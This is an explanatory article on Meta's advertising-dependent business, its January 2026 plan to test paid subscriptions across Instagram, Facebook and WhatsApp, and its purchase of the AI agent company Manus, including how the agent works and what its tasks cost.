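# Meta's paid subscriptions for Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp, and its purchase of Manus

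## How Meta made money before 2026

Meta Platforms is the American company behind Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The apps are free, and Meta earns nearly all of its income by selling advertising in them. In January 2026 Meta said it would also test paid subscriptions on Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp, with extra features and more use of its artificial intelligence (AI). The plan included Manus, which Meta had just bought for a reported $2 billion. Manus runs an AI agent, a system that uses tools such as a browser, files and code to carry out a task in many steps, instead of only answering in text. The subscriptions went on sale worldwide in May 2026. The purchase did not last, because the Chinese government ordered Meta to undo it.

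Meta did not urgently need a new source of income when it made these plans. Its advertising business was growing by more than a fifth a year, and the few things it already sold to users brought in very little by comparison.

### Advertising pays for the apps

Instagram is free to use, and businesses pay Meta to place ads among the posts. Meta uses what it knows about each person to choose which ads they see. Its income therefore depends on how many ads it shows and the average price of each. Meta (2025) reported that in the third quarter of 2025 the number of ads rose 14 percent and the average price rose 10 percent. Together, these increases (1.14 × 1.10 ≈ 1.25) account for nearly all of that quarter's 26 percent growth in advertising revenue.

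Meta was using AI to increase its ad revenue well before it offered AI subscriptions. When people spend more time in its apps, Meta can show them more ads, and when it predicts better who will buy what, advertisers will pay higher prices. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg credited AI recommendation systems with a 5 percent rise in time spent on Facebook that quarter. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said that in tests a new ad-ranking model had increased conversions on Instagram, such as purchases and sign-ups, by more than 2 percent.

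The accounts divide revenue into three lines, here in billions of dollars:

| | Third quarter 2025 | Full year 2025 | Full year 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 50.08 | 196.18 | 160.63 |
| "Other" revenue from the apps | 0.69 | 2.58 | 1.72 |
| Reality Labs (headsets and smart glasses) | 0.47 | 2.21 | 2.15 |
| Total | 51.24 | 200.97 | 164.50 |

Advertising made up almost 98 percent of Meta's revenue in 2025, as it had in 2024. Based on full-year figures (Meta, 2026), advertising brought in about $537 million a day, so the "other" revenue line for all of 2025 equaled less than five days of advertising revenue.

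An average of 3.58 billion people used at least one Meta app each day in December 2025. Meta counted more than 2 billion daily users each on Facebook and WhatsApp, and slightly fewer on Instagram. Dividing its 2025 advertising revenue by the 3.58 billion gives about $55 a person, or about $4.60 a month.

That average covers a wide spread between rich and poor markets. Regional figures from Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, give some idea of it. In the third quarter of 2026, Snap earned $11.07 per user in North America and $1.13 per user outside North America and Europe (Hutchinson, 2026, *Snapchat posts modest user increase in Q3*). A single worldwide price for opting out of advertising would be far too low for rich markets and far too high for poor ones.

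Meta's "other" revenue line combines payments from consumers and businesses. It grew 59 percent year on year in the third quarter of 2025, which Li attributed to paid messaging on WhatsApp and a subscription called Meta Verified. Businesses such as airlines and shops pay Meta to send customers boarding passes, delivery notices or offers on WhatsApp, and the customers pay nothing. Meta Verified is sold to both businesses and individuals. Because Meta reports the line as a single number, outsiders cannot work out from it how much consumers spent on subscriptions. But the whole line made up 1.3 percent of Meta's revenue in 2025, so Meta Verified supplied at most that share.

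### What Meta already charged for

Meta launched Meta Verified in Australia and New Zealand in February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk started selling Twitter's blue checkmark for $8 a month. It reached the United States in March. The subscription cost $11.99 a month on the web and $14.99 through Apple's or Google's app stores, which take a commission. Subscribers showed Meta a government ID and received a badge, monitoring for impostor accounts, and human support for account problems. These benefits matter most to people who make a living from their following or who might be impersonated. Ordinary users had little reason to subscribe, and subscribing did not remove ads.

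The other product, an ad-free subscription, came out of a legal dispute. European data protection law requires a company to have a valid legal ground for using personal data, and Meta had tried several for its personalized advertising. In July 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union cast serious doubt on the grounds that did not involve asking for consent. The court also remarked that a company could offer an equivalent service to people who refused, if necessary for an appropriate fee. Meta acted on that remark in November 2023. Facebook and Instagram users in the European Union, the wider European Economic Area and Switzerland could now either agree to personalized ads and use the services for free, or pay €9.99 a month on the web (€12.99 on a phone) to see no ads.

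Privacy campaigners objected that consent is not freely given when refusing it costs over a hundred euros a year. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's newer rules for the largest digital platforms, reached a similar view on different legal grounds, holding that Meta owed users an otherwise equivalent version of the service that used less of their data. In November 2024 Meta cut the price to €5.99 on the web and €7.99 on a phone, and gave users a free option, "less personalized ads", which uses much less information about them. The Commission still fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 for the original arrangement.

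Meta's statements to investors show that its European revenue came mainly from ads. In October 2025 Meta warned that the Commission might impose further changes to the less personalized ads, with "a significant negative impact on our European revenue". Three months later it said that it had agreed changes with the Commission and would start introducing them that quarter. Neither statement mentioned income from the ad-free subscription. The subscription was probably useful to Meta mainly because it helped the company legally justify the personalized ads that everyone else still saw.

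Meta Verified and the ad-free plan both charged a monthly fee, but only the ad-free plan reduced Meta's advertising revenue, which its fee had to replace. The people most likely to pay to remove ads were also likely to be heavy users with money to spend, whose attention advertisers value most, so a fee that only matched the average user's ad revenue could lose money. Meta Verified subscribers still saw ads, so their fees added to Meta's advertising revenue, and even a small fee was worthwhile if the extra features cost little to provide.

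Snapchat's prices fit this reasoning. Ammon News' *Snapchat surpasses 30M paid subscribers* (2026) lists the plan with extra features at $3.99 a month and the one without ads at $15.99. The more expensive plan also includes up to five terabytes of storage, so ads do not explain the whole price difference.

### Freemium, and two apps that had tried it

Charging for extras on top of a free product is known as freemium pricing. The free version is meant to attract as many people as possible, and a small minority pay for more. In most software, the paying minority has to cover the cost of the free users. On a social network with advertising, ads already cover that cost, and the free users are also the reason other people use the network. A paid plan that drove them away would make the network less valuable to its subscribers.

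The hard part of selling subscriptions is deciding what to withhold from free users. Snapchat argued in July 2026 that success would go to platforms whose paid features feel valuable "without making the core product feel less accessible". Snap has an interest in describing its own product this way, and it has not always met that standard. In 2025 it limited free storage for Memories, its archive of users' old photos and videos, and asked those over the limit to pay $1.99 a month or take out a subscription. Reducing what is free is often a quicker way to make a paid plan more attractive than improving the plan itself.

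Snapchat was nonetheless the most encouraging example available to Meta. It launched Snapchat+ in 2022, with early access to new features, custom chat wallpapers and an indicator showing whether friends had watched a story more than once. It later added Lens+, which sells AI image tools and augmented-reality effects for $8.99 a month, as well as the storage plans and the ad-free tier, Platinum. By November 2026 the four together had more than 30 million subscribers, Snapchat (2026) announced, up from 25 million in February. (Some news reports credited all 30 million to Snapchat+ alone, which is too many.)

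Snapchat had 977 million monthly users at the time, according to *Q3營收不及預期 Snap股後重挫* (2026), a report in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報. So about 3 percent of them were paying, four years after the first plan went on sale.

Snap's "other" revenue, most of it from Snapchat+, came to $190 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to the company's *Third quarter revenue increased 10% year-over-year to $1,507 million*. That was nearly 13 percent of Snap's revenue, while Meta's "other" line made up 1.3 percent of Meta's revenue in the same quarter. Snap is a small company with a comparatively weak advertising business, and the same amount would barely show in Meta's accounts.

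X, formerly Twitter, had done less well. Its Premium plans offered the checkmark, tools for people who post professionally, and fewer ads, or none on the more expensive Premium+. Precise figures became public in May 2026, when X's parent company, SpaceX, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) before selling shares to the public. According to Social Media Today's summary of the filing, X had 4.4 million Premium and Premium+ subscribers among some 550 million users, or 0.8 percent. Revenue from subscriptions to X and to Grok, the group's AI chatbot, rose by $365 million in 2025. X sold $1.8 billion of advertising that year, less than half of what Twitter had sold in 2022, so subscriptions had not come close to replacing the lost advertising revenue.

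In October 2026 the group folded X Premium into a broader AI subscription that includes Grok, the programming tool Cursor and the checkmark, which Musk had previously sold on its own. SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) lists prices from $8 to $200 a month.

These two cases allow a rough estimate of what Meta might have hoped to earn. If 0.8 percent of its 3.58 billion daily users paid $3.99 a month, Meta would take in about $1.4 billion a year, or about $5.1 billion if 3 percent paid. Both figures are generous because they leave out app-store commissions and the lower prices Meta would have to charge in poorer countries. Even the higher figure is less than 3 percent of Meta's advertising revenue in 2025.

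### Two free AI products

Meta AI, the company's general chat assistant, was free in late 2025. It had its own app, and people could also use it inside Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, which largely explains how many users it had. Zuckerberg said in October 2025 that it had more than a billion monthly users. A monthly count includes both people who tried the assistant once from a search bar and those who relied on it daily.

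In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes, also free, inside the Meta AI app. Vibes is a feed of short AI-generated videos, and users can make their own by describing a clip in words or altering someone else's. Li told investors in October that image and video creation in the app had grown more than tenfold since the launch, though she gave no starting figure. Zuckerberg said that people were coming back to Vibes and that use was growing quickly from week to week. He saw it as the start of a third stage of social media: first came posts from friends, then posts from professional creators, and now a large amount of material made with AI.

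Giving both away was Meta's normal practice. An executive described it on the January 2025 earnings call, which Fortune (2025) published: "We scale it to be large. We build out the business around it." That business had nearly always been advertising. Threads, Meta's rival to X, had followed this course, and WhatsApp's status updates were following it during 2025.

AI fits this pattern less easily because each use costs more. When someone uploads a video to Instagram, Meta stores it and can show it to a million people. For each viewer, its software has to score a number of candidate videos and send the best ones. This takes an enormous amount of computing at Meta's scale but little per viewer, and the ads shown every few posts pay for it. A chat assistant has to compose each answer afresh for a single reader. It generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires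 another pass through a very large model, so a long answer takes several times as much computing as a short one. Generating video takes even more, since the model must produce every frame and usually refines the whole clip over many rounds. An agent runs its model again at each step of a task, and one request can lead to dozens of steps.

Somebody who scrolls through Instagram for an extra hour sees more ads and earns Meta more money, but an extra hour with a free assistant that carries no ads increases Meta's costs. Meta did find one indirect way to earn money from its assistant in December 2025, when it began using people's conversations with Meta AI in most countries to help choose the ads they saw elsewhere in its apps. Companies that charge for AI commonly control these costs by limiting how much customers can use it. On the X Subscription, for example, the $30 plan allows four times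 as much AI use as the $8 plan, and the $200 plan allows fifty times as much.

The cost per user of Meta's free AI is unknown. Meta's capital spending rose from $39.2 billion in 2024 to $72.2 billion in 2025, mostly for servers, data centers and networks, and the company expected to spend far more in 2026. But the same machines also rank feeds, select ads and train new models, and Zuckerberg said the advertising business alone could profitably use much more computing power than it was getting.

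The costs of Vibes fall between those of the feed and the assistant. A clip is expensive to make, but Meta can then show it to any number of people as cheaply as any other short video. This made it natural for Meta to charge for making videos and keep them free to watch.

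## What Manus was and why Meta bought it, March to December 2025

While Meta AI and Vibes were free, Manus began selling paid plans for its agent in March 2025, the month it launched. By December it reported subscriptions worth $100 million a year. The company behind it, Butterfly Effect, had Chinese founders and spent much of 2025 moving out of China.

### From a browser extension to an agent

Xiao Hong, the chief executive, had developed apps for WeChat, China's dominant messaging service. In 2022 he founded Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to The Wire China (2026). Its first product, Monica, was a browser extension that used other companies' language models to summarize web videos and documents. ChinaTalk's *Manus* reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offered $30 million for the business in early 2024. ByteDance wanted to absorb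 the team and its technology into its AI assistant, Doubao, but Xiao turned the offer down.

His co-founders were Zhang Tao, who ran product, and Ji Yichao, also known as "Peak", who became chief scientist. Ji had previously founded Peak Labs, which made what Caixin Global (2025) describes as a knowledge engine. He had trained language models from scratch there, but OpenAI's GPT-3 made them obsolete, which persuaded him that Manus should run on the best models from other companies.

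The team released a preview to invited users on March 6, 2025. A demonstration video showed the agent screening résumés, planning a trip and analyzing stocks, and demand for invitations was so high that some codes resold for more than 10,000 yuan (about $1,400), TechNode (2025) reported. According to the Internet Governance Project (2026), Chinese state media and the Wuhan government hailed Manus as "the next DeepSeek", a reference to the Chinese lab whose cheap and capable model had startled American competitors two months earlier. The comparison was loose because Manus, unlike DeepSeek, did not train its own models.

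People who got access had mixed experiences. In a report in Fortune (2025), the cancer researcher Derya Unutmaz praised the quality of the results but found Manus slower than Deep Research, a competing agent from OpenAI. Others complained of crashes and factual mistakes. Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University, called it "a half-finished product" and suspected that the company had hurried to be first in order to attract investors. BGR's reviewer wrote that it failed at most of the tasks it was given. At launch, the company also claimed that Manus beat OpenAI's agents on GAIA, a test of how well AI assistants browse the web and use software. Newer agents have since far surpassed both products.

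### Leaving China

In April 2025 Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led a $75 million funding round that reportedly valued Butterfly Effect at about $500 million. SiliconANGLE's *Chinese startup behind Manus reportedly raises $75M in funding* (2025) reports that this was five times the company's valuation in its previous round, when it raised about $10 million from the Chinese investors Tencent and HSG.

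US rules had restricted investment in Chinese AI companies since January 2025, and the Treasury Department began looking into the Benchmark deal. Benchmark's lawyers had reportedly concluded that the rules did not apply, because Manus trained no foundation model of its own and its parent company was in the Cayman Islands. Some other venture capitalists still saw the investment as a national security risk, according to The Information. Osawa reported in *Startup Behind Manus AI Agent Navigates U.S.-China Tensions After Benchmark Deal* that Butterfly Effect's leaders were soon discussing a headquarters outside China.

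The founders had already set up a Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte, in 2023, under a Cayman Islands holding company. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) says operational control shifted from the Beijing company to the Singapore one in mid-2025. The founders moved to Singapore in May, according to The Decoder's *The startup behind Manus AI shuts down its entire China team*. On June 18, Zhang told a conference there that the company's headquarters was in Singapore and that it had other offices in Tokyo and California.

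Manus had about 120 employees in China. It transferred some 40 technical staff to Singapore and laid off the rest, according to a report cited in City News Service's *China's AI agent Manus relocates HQ to Singapore*. The company also closed its Beijing and Wuhan offices, deleted its Chinese social media account and blocked visitors with Chinese internet addresses. It told the Chinese news outlet The Paper that it was adjusting some teams to improve efficiency, TechNode (2025) reported in July.

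Efficiency can hardly have been the main reason. On a podcast that year, Xiao estimated that users abroad might be five times as willing to pay for software as users in China. Manus also depended on the Claude models made by Anthropic, an American company that stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership during 2025. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, told The Wire China that Manus would have lost its core product if it had stayed Chinese. McGuire helped design the American restrictions and has reason to credit them, but Manus did depend on Claude.

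The company had not formally cut all its ties with China. In January 2026 The Wire China found that Xiao was still the legal representative of Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology and its second-largest shareholder. The Chinese version of Monica was still online, and all the founders were still Chinese citizens.

### How the agent carried out a task

In March 2025 Ji said that Manus ran on Claude and on adapted versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. By the end of the year Manus relied mainly on Claude. Butterfly Effect's own contribution was the software around the model, which gave the model tools, stored its results and controlled the text it received at each step, known as its context. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, Ji (2025) explained how the team managed this context. He argued that working on it let Manus release improvements within hours, rather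 than the weeks needed to retrain a model, and benefit whenever another company produced a better model.

Suppose a user asked for a report on the German market for electric bicycles. Manus would start a virtual computer in the cloud, with a browser, a file system and the ability to run code. For a complex request like this, the model usually began by writing a to-do list to a file. The list might include finding sales figures, identifying the main manufacturers, comparing prices, drawing charts and writing the report.

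The agent then worked in a loop. The model received the user's request and a record of everything done so far, and chose one action, such as opening a trade association's website. The software carried out that action on the virtual computer and added the action and its result to the record, which the model used to choose the next action. An average task took around 50 of these actions, or tool calls, according to Ji.

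A few long web pages could overfill the context, and models tend to become less reliable well before it is full. Manus therefore used files as memory. It could drop the text of a long article on bicycle sales from the context as long as it kept the web address, because the model could reopen the page if it needed a figure. The agent also rewrote its to-do list as it finished items, which put the remaining goals at the end of the context, where the model was less likely to lose track of them.

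The model would draw the charts by writing and running a short program. If the program failed, Manus left the error message in the context, because the team had found that this made a model less likely to repeat the mistake. Yong Qian, a company founder who tried the agent in March, said it worked through its list step by step, fixed problems as they arose and asked for further instructions when it needed them. At the end, Manus would give the user a written report of the findings.

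This way of checking works best on errors that the computer can detect. A program that crashes produces an error message, but an outdated sales figure copied from an unreliable website does not, so it can end up in the finished report unnoticed. Ji wrote that during repetitive work, such as reviewing a batch of 20 résumés, Manus also tended to repeat earlier actions even where they no longer fitted. The team countered this by slightly varying the wording and format of the records that the model saw.

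By July 2025 the team had rebuilt this framework four times, and it kept changing. In December, Schmid (2025) reported in *Context Engineering for AI Agents* that Ji had since described new ways to coordinate several agents and limit the loss of quality in long contexts.

### Why a task cost so much more than a chat reply

The loop is expensive because the model must process the whole context again at every step. AI companies charge for their models by the token, and in Manus input tokens outnumbered output tokens by about 100 to 1.

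As a rough example, suppose the context starts at 5,000 tokens, mostly instructions and descriptions of tools, and grows by 1,000 tokens after each of 50 steps. The total input is 50 × 5,000 + 1,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 49), or 1,475,000 tokens. At 100 input tokens for each output token, the output comes to 14,750 tokens. In 2025 Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens for Claude Sonnet, its mid-range model, and $15 per million output tokens. It charged $0.30 per million for cached input, meaning text at the start of the context that its computers had already processed and stored.

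| | One chat reply | Agent task of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 1,000 | 1,475,000 |
| Output tokens | 500 | 14,750 |
| Model cost without caching | about $0.01 | about $4.65 |
| Model cost with caching | about $0.01 | about $0.81 |

Even with caching at every step, the agent task costs almost 80 times as much as the chat reply, not counting the virtual computer and any paid data. Caching works only while the beginning of the context stays exactly the same. Including the time of day in the opening instructions breaks it, so the team left such details out. For the same reason, Manus avoided adding or removing tools during a task and instead temporarily blocked the ones it did not want the model to choose.

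The step sizes here are assumptions, but the scale seems about right given the company's own totals. By December 2025 Manus had processed more than 147 trillion tokens and created more than 80 million virtual computers, or roughly 1.8 million tokens per computer.

Manus passed these costs on through credits. A subscriber received a monthly allowance, and each task used credits according to the tokens, computer time and outside data services it needed. *Meta just bought Manus, an AI startup everyone has been talking about* gives the early prices as $39 and $199 a month. Manus' *What are credits?* lists allowances of 3,900 credits for the Starter plan and 19,900 for the Pro plan, so a credit cost about one cent.

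The same page lists a chart of basketball players' scoring efficiency, which took 15 minutes and 200 credits, or about $2, and a web app that reported on events in the night sky, which took 80 minutes and 900 credits, or about $9. The $39 plan therefore covered four such apps a month. Manus later halved the price of a credit. Around the end of 2025, a $20 membership came with 4,000 credits, according to Manus' *What are the rules for credits consumption?*

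Customers could not easily predict their bills. Manus' documentation mentions cost estimates on the user's dashboard, but a Manus help page says the agent cannot judge or regulate its own use of credits. Unused monthly credits expired. The company refunded credits when a task failed because of a technical fault on its side, but this rule would not obviously cover a finished report with wrong figures. Manus' *How Credits Work* advises customers to save credits by using the ordinary chat mode for simple questions.

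### Revenue and users at the time of the sale

The revenue figures all come from Manus. Ji announced an annual run rate of $90 million at an event in Singapore on August 20, 2025. An annual run rate is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year, so Manus had not earned that much. On December 17 the company reported more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue, which comes from subscriptions, and a total run rate of over $125 million, which also includes charges based on use.

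Manus also said it had grown by more than 20 percent a month since it released version 1.5 in October. Anna Fang of ZhenFund, a Chinese venture capital firm and early investor in the company, gave a range of 20 to 30 percent, according to Caixin Global (2025). At 20 percent a month, $87 million would grow to $125 million in two months. If the August and December run rates measure the same thing, revenue barely grew between August and October, and growth had accelerated only shortly before Meta bought the company.

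Manus and Meta both spoke of "millions" of users, but neither published how many paid. Revenue sets a rough limit on that number, since subscriptions worth $100 million a year, or about $8.3 million a month, equal some 420,000 people paying $20 a month or 210,000 paying $39. Most users must therefore have used Manus for free. Sacra's *Manus at $90M/year* estimated that Japan, the Middle East and the United States were its largest markets by revenue.

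It is unknown whether Manus made a profit. Its 147 trillion tokens would have cost $44 million at $0.30 per million, the price of cached input on Claude Sonnet, and much of the text would have been charged at a higher rate. Manus may have paid less, through discounts or by using Qwen for some of the work. But its revenue started from zero in March, so the total for 2025 must have been well below the $125 million run rate, and the cost of models probably took a large share of it.

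### The December 2025 deal

Meta announced the purchase on December 29, 2025. It had first approached Manus in October or November, according to Caixin Global. TechRadar's *Meta buys Manus for $2 billion to power high-stakes AI agent race* reported that Manus was trying to raise money at a valuation of $2 billion at the time. Once serious talks began, the two sides reached agreement in about ten days, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Buy Manus, an AI Startup With Chinese Roots* (2025).

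Neither company disclosed the price, and Meta's law firm, Davis Polk, also omitted it from its announcement, *Meta Platforms acquisition of Manus AI*. The usual figure of $2 billion comes from press reports. The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg both wrote "more than $2 billion", with Bloomberg citing unnamed people familiar with the deal, while The Decoder (2025) put it at $3 billion, so $2 billion is probably a minimum. That amount was four times Manus's April valuation and 16 times its annual run rate, but Meta took in as much from advertising in less than four days.

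Meta said it would keep selling the Manus service and use Manus's technology to offer agents in Meta's consumer and business products, including Meta AI. Manus promised customers that it would keep selling subscriptions through its own app and website and would stay in Singapore. It hoped to eventually offer the subscription to the businesses and people on Meta's platforms, and Meta took up that idea in its January plan. Xiao said the company would gain a stronger foundation "without changing how Manus works or how decisions are made".

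Meta's main reason for buying Manus was that it had a finished product with paying customers. In June 2025 Meta had invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. The deal gave Meta expertise and a large stake in Scale AI, but no AI service to sell to the public. Wang praised the Manus team for "exploring the capability overhang of today's models", meaning abilities that existing models have but most products do not yet use. But Xiao was to report to Javier Olivan, Meta's chief operating officer, rather than to Wang. The Decoder took this as a sign that Meta wanted Manus more for its product than for research, and the January plan to sell Manus by subscription fits that reading.

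Manus had its own reasons to sell. Expanding worldwide without a large partner would have been difficult and expensive, and its costs rose with every task its customers ran. Meta had billions of users and its own data centers.

The purchase did not give Meta a leading AI model. Manus ran mainly on Claude, which was made by Anthropic, a competitor of Meta's that could raise its prices or cut off access. Ji had designed the system to work with different models, so Meta could in principle replace Claude with its own, but the results would then depend on how good Meta's model was. Sacra pointed to a related threat from Anthropic and OpenAI, which were building agents into their own products. An agent company that buys its model from a competitor has to offer something that the competitor's own agent lacks.

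Constellation Research's *Meta hopes to accelerate its AI agent plans with Manus acquisition* (2025) raised a more ordinary worry about takeovers, that Meta might slow Manus down.

Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG had reportedly invested in Butterfly Effect. On December 30 a Meta spokesperson said there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI" after the deal, and that Manus would end its services and operations in China, according to Fortune's *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025). Neowin's *Meta acquires Manus AI, plans to integrate agents while keeping service independent* described the deal as a full acquisition, unlike recent ones in which technology companies had mainly hired a start-up's staff or licensed its technology.

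Two weeks later, The Wire China could not establish which Butterfly Effect company had sold Manus, or whether Meta now owned the one in Beijing. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said Meta would wind down the Chinese version of Monica but gave no date. The deal closed before the end of 2025, and by April 2026 Benchmark had paid out its proceeds to its investors, according to The Information.

The promise to remove Chinese owners answered the objections that American critics had raised since April, but if anything it made the deal less acceptable to the Chinese government, because it completed the company's departure from China. The Decoder reported that some officials in Beijing had held Manus up as proof of China's strength in AI and now saw the United States acquiring technology that Chinese engineers had built. China's commerce ministry announced a review of the deal in January 2026, less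 than two weeks after Meta's announcement.

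## What Meta announced in January 2026

Four weeks after announcing the purchase of Manus, Meta told the technology news site TechCrunch that it would test paid subscriptions on Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp. TechCrunch published Aisha Malik's story on January 26, 2026. Meta issued no press release, as VICE's *Would You Pay to Use Facebook, Instagram, and WhatsApp?* (2026) pointed out. Most other reports repeated Malik's article, sometimes adding a few words from a Meta spokesperson. Many also listed features that the developer Alessandro Paluzzi had found in Instagram's unreleased code but that Meta had not confirmed.

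### What Meta confirmed

Meta said the tests would take place "in the coming months" and that the core functions of all three apps would stay free. Subscribers would get special features, more use of AI and "more control over how they share and connect", as quoted in MacRumors' *Premium Subscriptions Coming to Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp* (2026). PetaPixel's *Meta Will Trial Premium Subscriptions for Instagram and Facebook* (2026) reports that a spokesperson told CNBC the subscriptions would "unlock more productivity and creativity". These statements did not identify specific features.

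Each app would have its own paid features, and Meta would test various features and bundles. Meta did not specify whether a bundle meant a group of features within one app or a single price covering several apps. PetaPixel understood the plan as a separate offer for each app rather than one package for all of them.

Malik wrote that Meta did not appear to be "locked into one strategy". VICE was unsure whether this came from Meta or was her own impression, but other outlets attributed it to the company. Ananthu C U wrote in *Meta to test paid subscriptions with AI features across Instagram, Facebook* (2026) that Meta "said it is not committed to a single subscription strategy". Malik's reading was reasonable, since a company testing several versions of a product has presumably not settled on one.

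The new subscriptions would be separate from Meta Verified, the paid badge and account-protection service. Meta Verified mainly serves creators and businesses, and Meta said it would apply what it had learned there to plans for a wider public. Malwarebytes' *Meta confirms it’s working on premium subscription for its apps* (2026) distinguished the new subscriptions from the ad-free subscription that Meta sold in the European Union and had since extended to the United Kingdom. Meta did not promise fewer ads under the new plan, so the fees would presumably come on top of advertising revenue, as they did with Meta Verified.

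### The plans for Manus and Vibes

Meta planned to build Manus into its own products and to keep selling it separately to businesses. It had already set out both plans in its December statement on the purchase, which Fierce Network reproduced. In January, Meta made Manus part of a broader move toward paid subscriptions.

The separate service already had prices, customers and a system of credits, and Meta could expand it by offering it to the millions of businesses that advertised on its apps. Building the agent into Instagram or WhatsApp was harder commercially, because most of their users had never paid Meta anything and an agent is expensive to run. A 50-step task cost roughly 81 cents in model use at 2025 prices, even with caching. If 1% of Meta's 3.58 billion daily users each ran one such task a day for free, Meta would spend about $10.6 billion a year. Meta might have lowered that cost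 by using its own models, but it would still have needed to limit free use or charge for the agent.

Meta was more specific about Vibes. It planned to let everyone make a limited number of videos each month for free and to sell subscriptions that allowed more. It did not announce a charge for watching. The monthly limit would cap Meta's cost per free user while still letting all free users add videos to the feed.

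Charging by the number of videos is also simpler than using credits, as Manus did, because two clips of the same length and quality need about the same amount of computing, whereas one agent task can need several times as much as another. Meta did not say how many videos would be free, or whether altering someone else's clip would count toward the limit. Demand was growing. Susan Li, the finance chief, said later that week that the number of people creating images or video in Meta AI each day had tripled in a year.

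### What Paluzzi found in Instagram's code

App updates often contain code for features that the company has not yet switched on. Paluzzi searches this code and publishes what he finds. On January 22, he wrote on X that Instagram was working on a paid subscription. He listed three features: unlimited audience lists, a list of accounts that do not follow the user back, and a way to watch a Story without appearing in its list of viewers.

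Instagram Stories are photos and videos that disappear after 24 hours. A user could already restrict a Story to a list called Close Friends. With unlimited lists, they could post one Story for relatives, another for colleagues and a third for a sports team.

Instagram users could already work out who did not follow them back, but doing so without help was tedious. Gutelle (2026), in *Instagram’s rumored paid tier would let subscribers see who doesn’t follow them*, noted that people used outside services such as Followers Tracker and Unfolks, and suggested that Instagram could take over their business. Business Today's *Instagram may be developing a paid tier that reveals who isn’t following* (2026) pointed out that using outside apps to watch Stories anonymously put people's privacy and accounts at risk. With a feature inside Instagram, users would not have to trust another company with their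 accounts.

People who post a Story can normally see who watched it. Anonymous viewing would let subscribers watch without being identified, so Meta would be charging for a feature that makes a free one less reliable for other users.

None of these three features depends on AI, and all are probably cheap to run. By contrast, a heavy user of Manus or Vibes could easily cost Meta more than a small monthly fee. Audience lists fit Meta's promise of more control over sharing. Paluzzi also thought the subscription might include a "Super Like" and a way to search the list of a Story's viewers, according to Business Today.

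On January 23 Paluzzi reported a shortcut to Manus in Instagram's settings. It appeared between the entries for Meta Quest and Login, with the text "Research, create and build with Manus", according to Tech-ish's *Instagram tests ability to leave ‘Close Friends’ lists, a new premium subscription* (2026). Tech-ish took the position as a sign of a dedicated workspace for creators, but Meta Quest is the company's virtual reality headset, so the shortcut could equally have been a plain link to another Meta product. It did not show that Manus could do anything inside Instagram, or that an Instagram subscription would include it.

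Unreleased code is good evidence that engineers have worked on a feature, but weaker evidence that the public will get it. Tech-ish warned that Instagram often drops or changes such features before release. In late March, Bloomberg's *Instagram Testing New Premium Subscription Offering* (2026) described a live test that included both unlimited lists and anonymous viewing, so Paluzzi was largely right.

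### How news reports combined the two

Meta's statement was vague and Paluzzi's list was concrete, so reporters tended to use the list to explain the statement. Lovejoy's *Brace yourself for paid subscriptions to Instagram, WhatsApp, and Facebook*, on the Apple news site 9to5Mac, said that Meta had "provided specifics" about Instagram and then gave Paluzzi's three features. Malwarebytes called the same examples unconfirmed. On January 30, four days after Meta said the new plans were separate from Meta Verified, Tech-ish still wrote that the features might become part of it.

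According to another leak, reported earlier by the Spanish newspaper El País, WhatsApp was developing a subscription to remove ads from its Status and Channels sections. Lacsina (2026), in *Meta to test premium subscriptions on Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp*, presented this as part of the same push for subscription revenue, whereas Notebookcheck's *Meta confirms new subscriptions for Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook* treated it as a different product. Notebookcheck's reading fits better with Meta's statement to TechCrunch, which was about extra features.

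Commentators also had to guess at Meta's motives. Lacsina cited market and regulatory pressure on digital advertising. Meta did face regulatory pressure, at least in Europe, but its advertising revenue had just grown 24 percent in a year, so a weak market cannot have been the reason.

Tom's Guide (2026) argued that AI raises the cost of serving each user and that subscriptions could act as a "pressure valve". Subscription revenue could plausibly cover the extra computing that subscribers use, but not Meta's investment in AI. Meta expected capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026, at least $43 billion more than in 2025. To bring in $43 billion a year at $3.99 a month, the price of Snapchat+, Meta would need nearly 900 million subscribers, about a quarter of everyone who uses one of its apps each day.

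The research firm Forrester (2026) calculated that Meta could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a month if 5 percent of its users subscribed. Snapchat has offered subscriptions for four years, and only about 3 percent of its users subscribe.

### What Meta did not say

Meta gave no prices and named no countries. Its only indication of timing was "in the coming months", from which VICE concluded that the tests would probably begin sometime in 2026. Meta described no specific paid features for Facebook or WhatsApp. It promised expanded AI but didn't say whether subscribers would get a better model, higher limits or new tools, or whether free users of Meta AI would face tighter limits.

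It was also unclear which subscription, if any, would include Manus. Meta could have added the agent to the Instagram plan, sold a separate AI plan for all its apps, or given everyone a small free allowance. The choice would have greatly affected the price. At 81 cents a task, a $3.99 monthly fee would cover fewer than five tasks, and fewer still after app-store commissions. A cheap plan for Instagram features could therefore hardly have included regular use of the agent.

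### The earnings call on January 28

Meta reported its annual results two days after the TechCrunch story. In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg told investors that "we're starting to see agents really work". He argued that much of an agent's value comes from the context it can access, and that Meta's AI could understand people's history, interests, content and relationships. This was a reason to build an agent into Meta's apps, since the separate Manus service had only the information its customers gave it.

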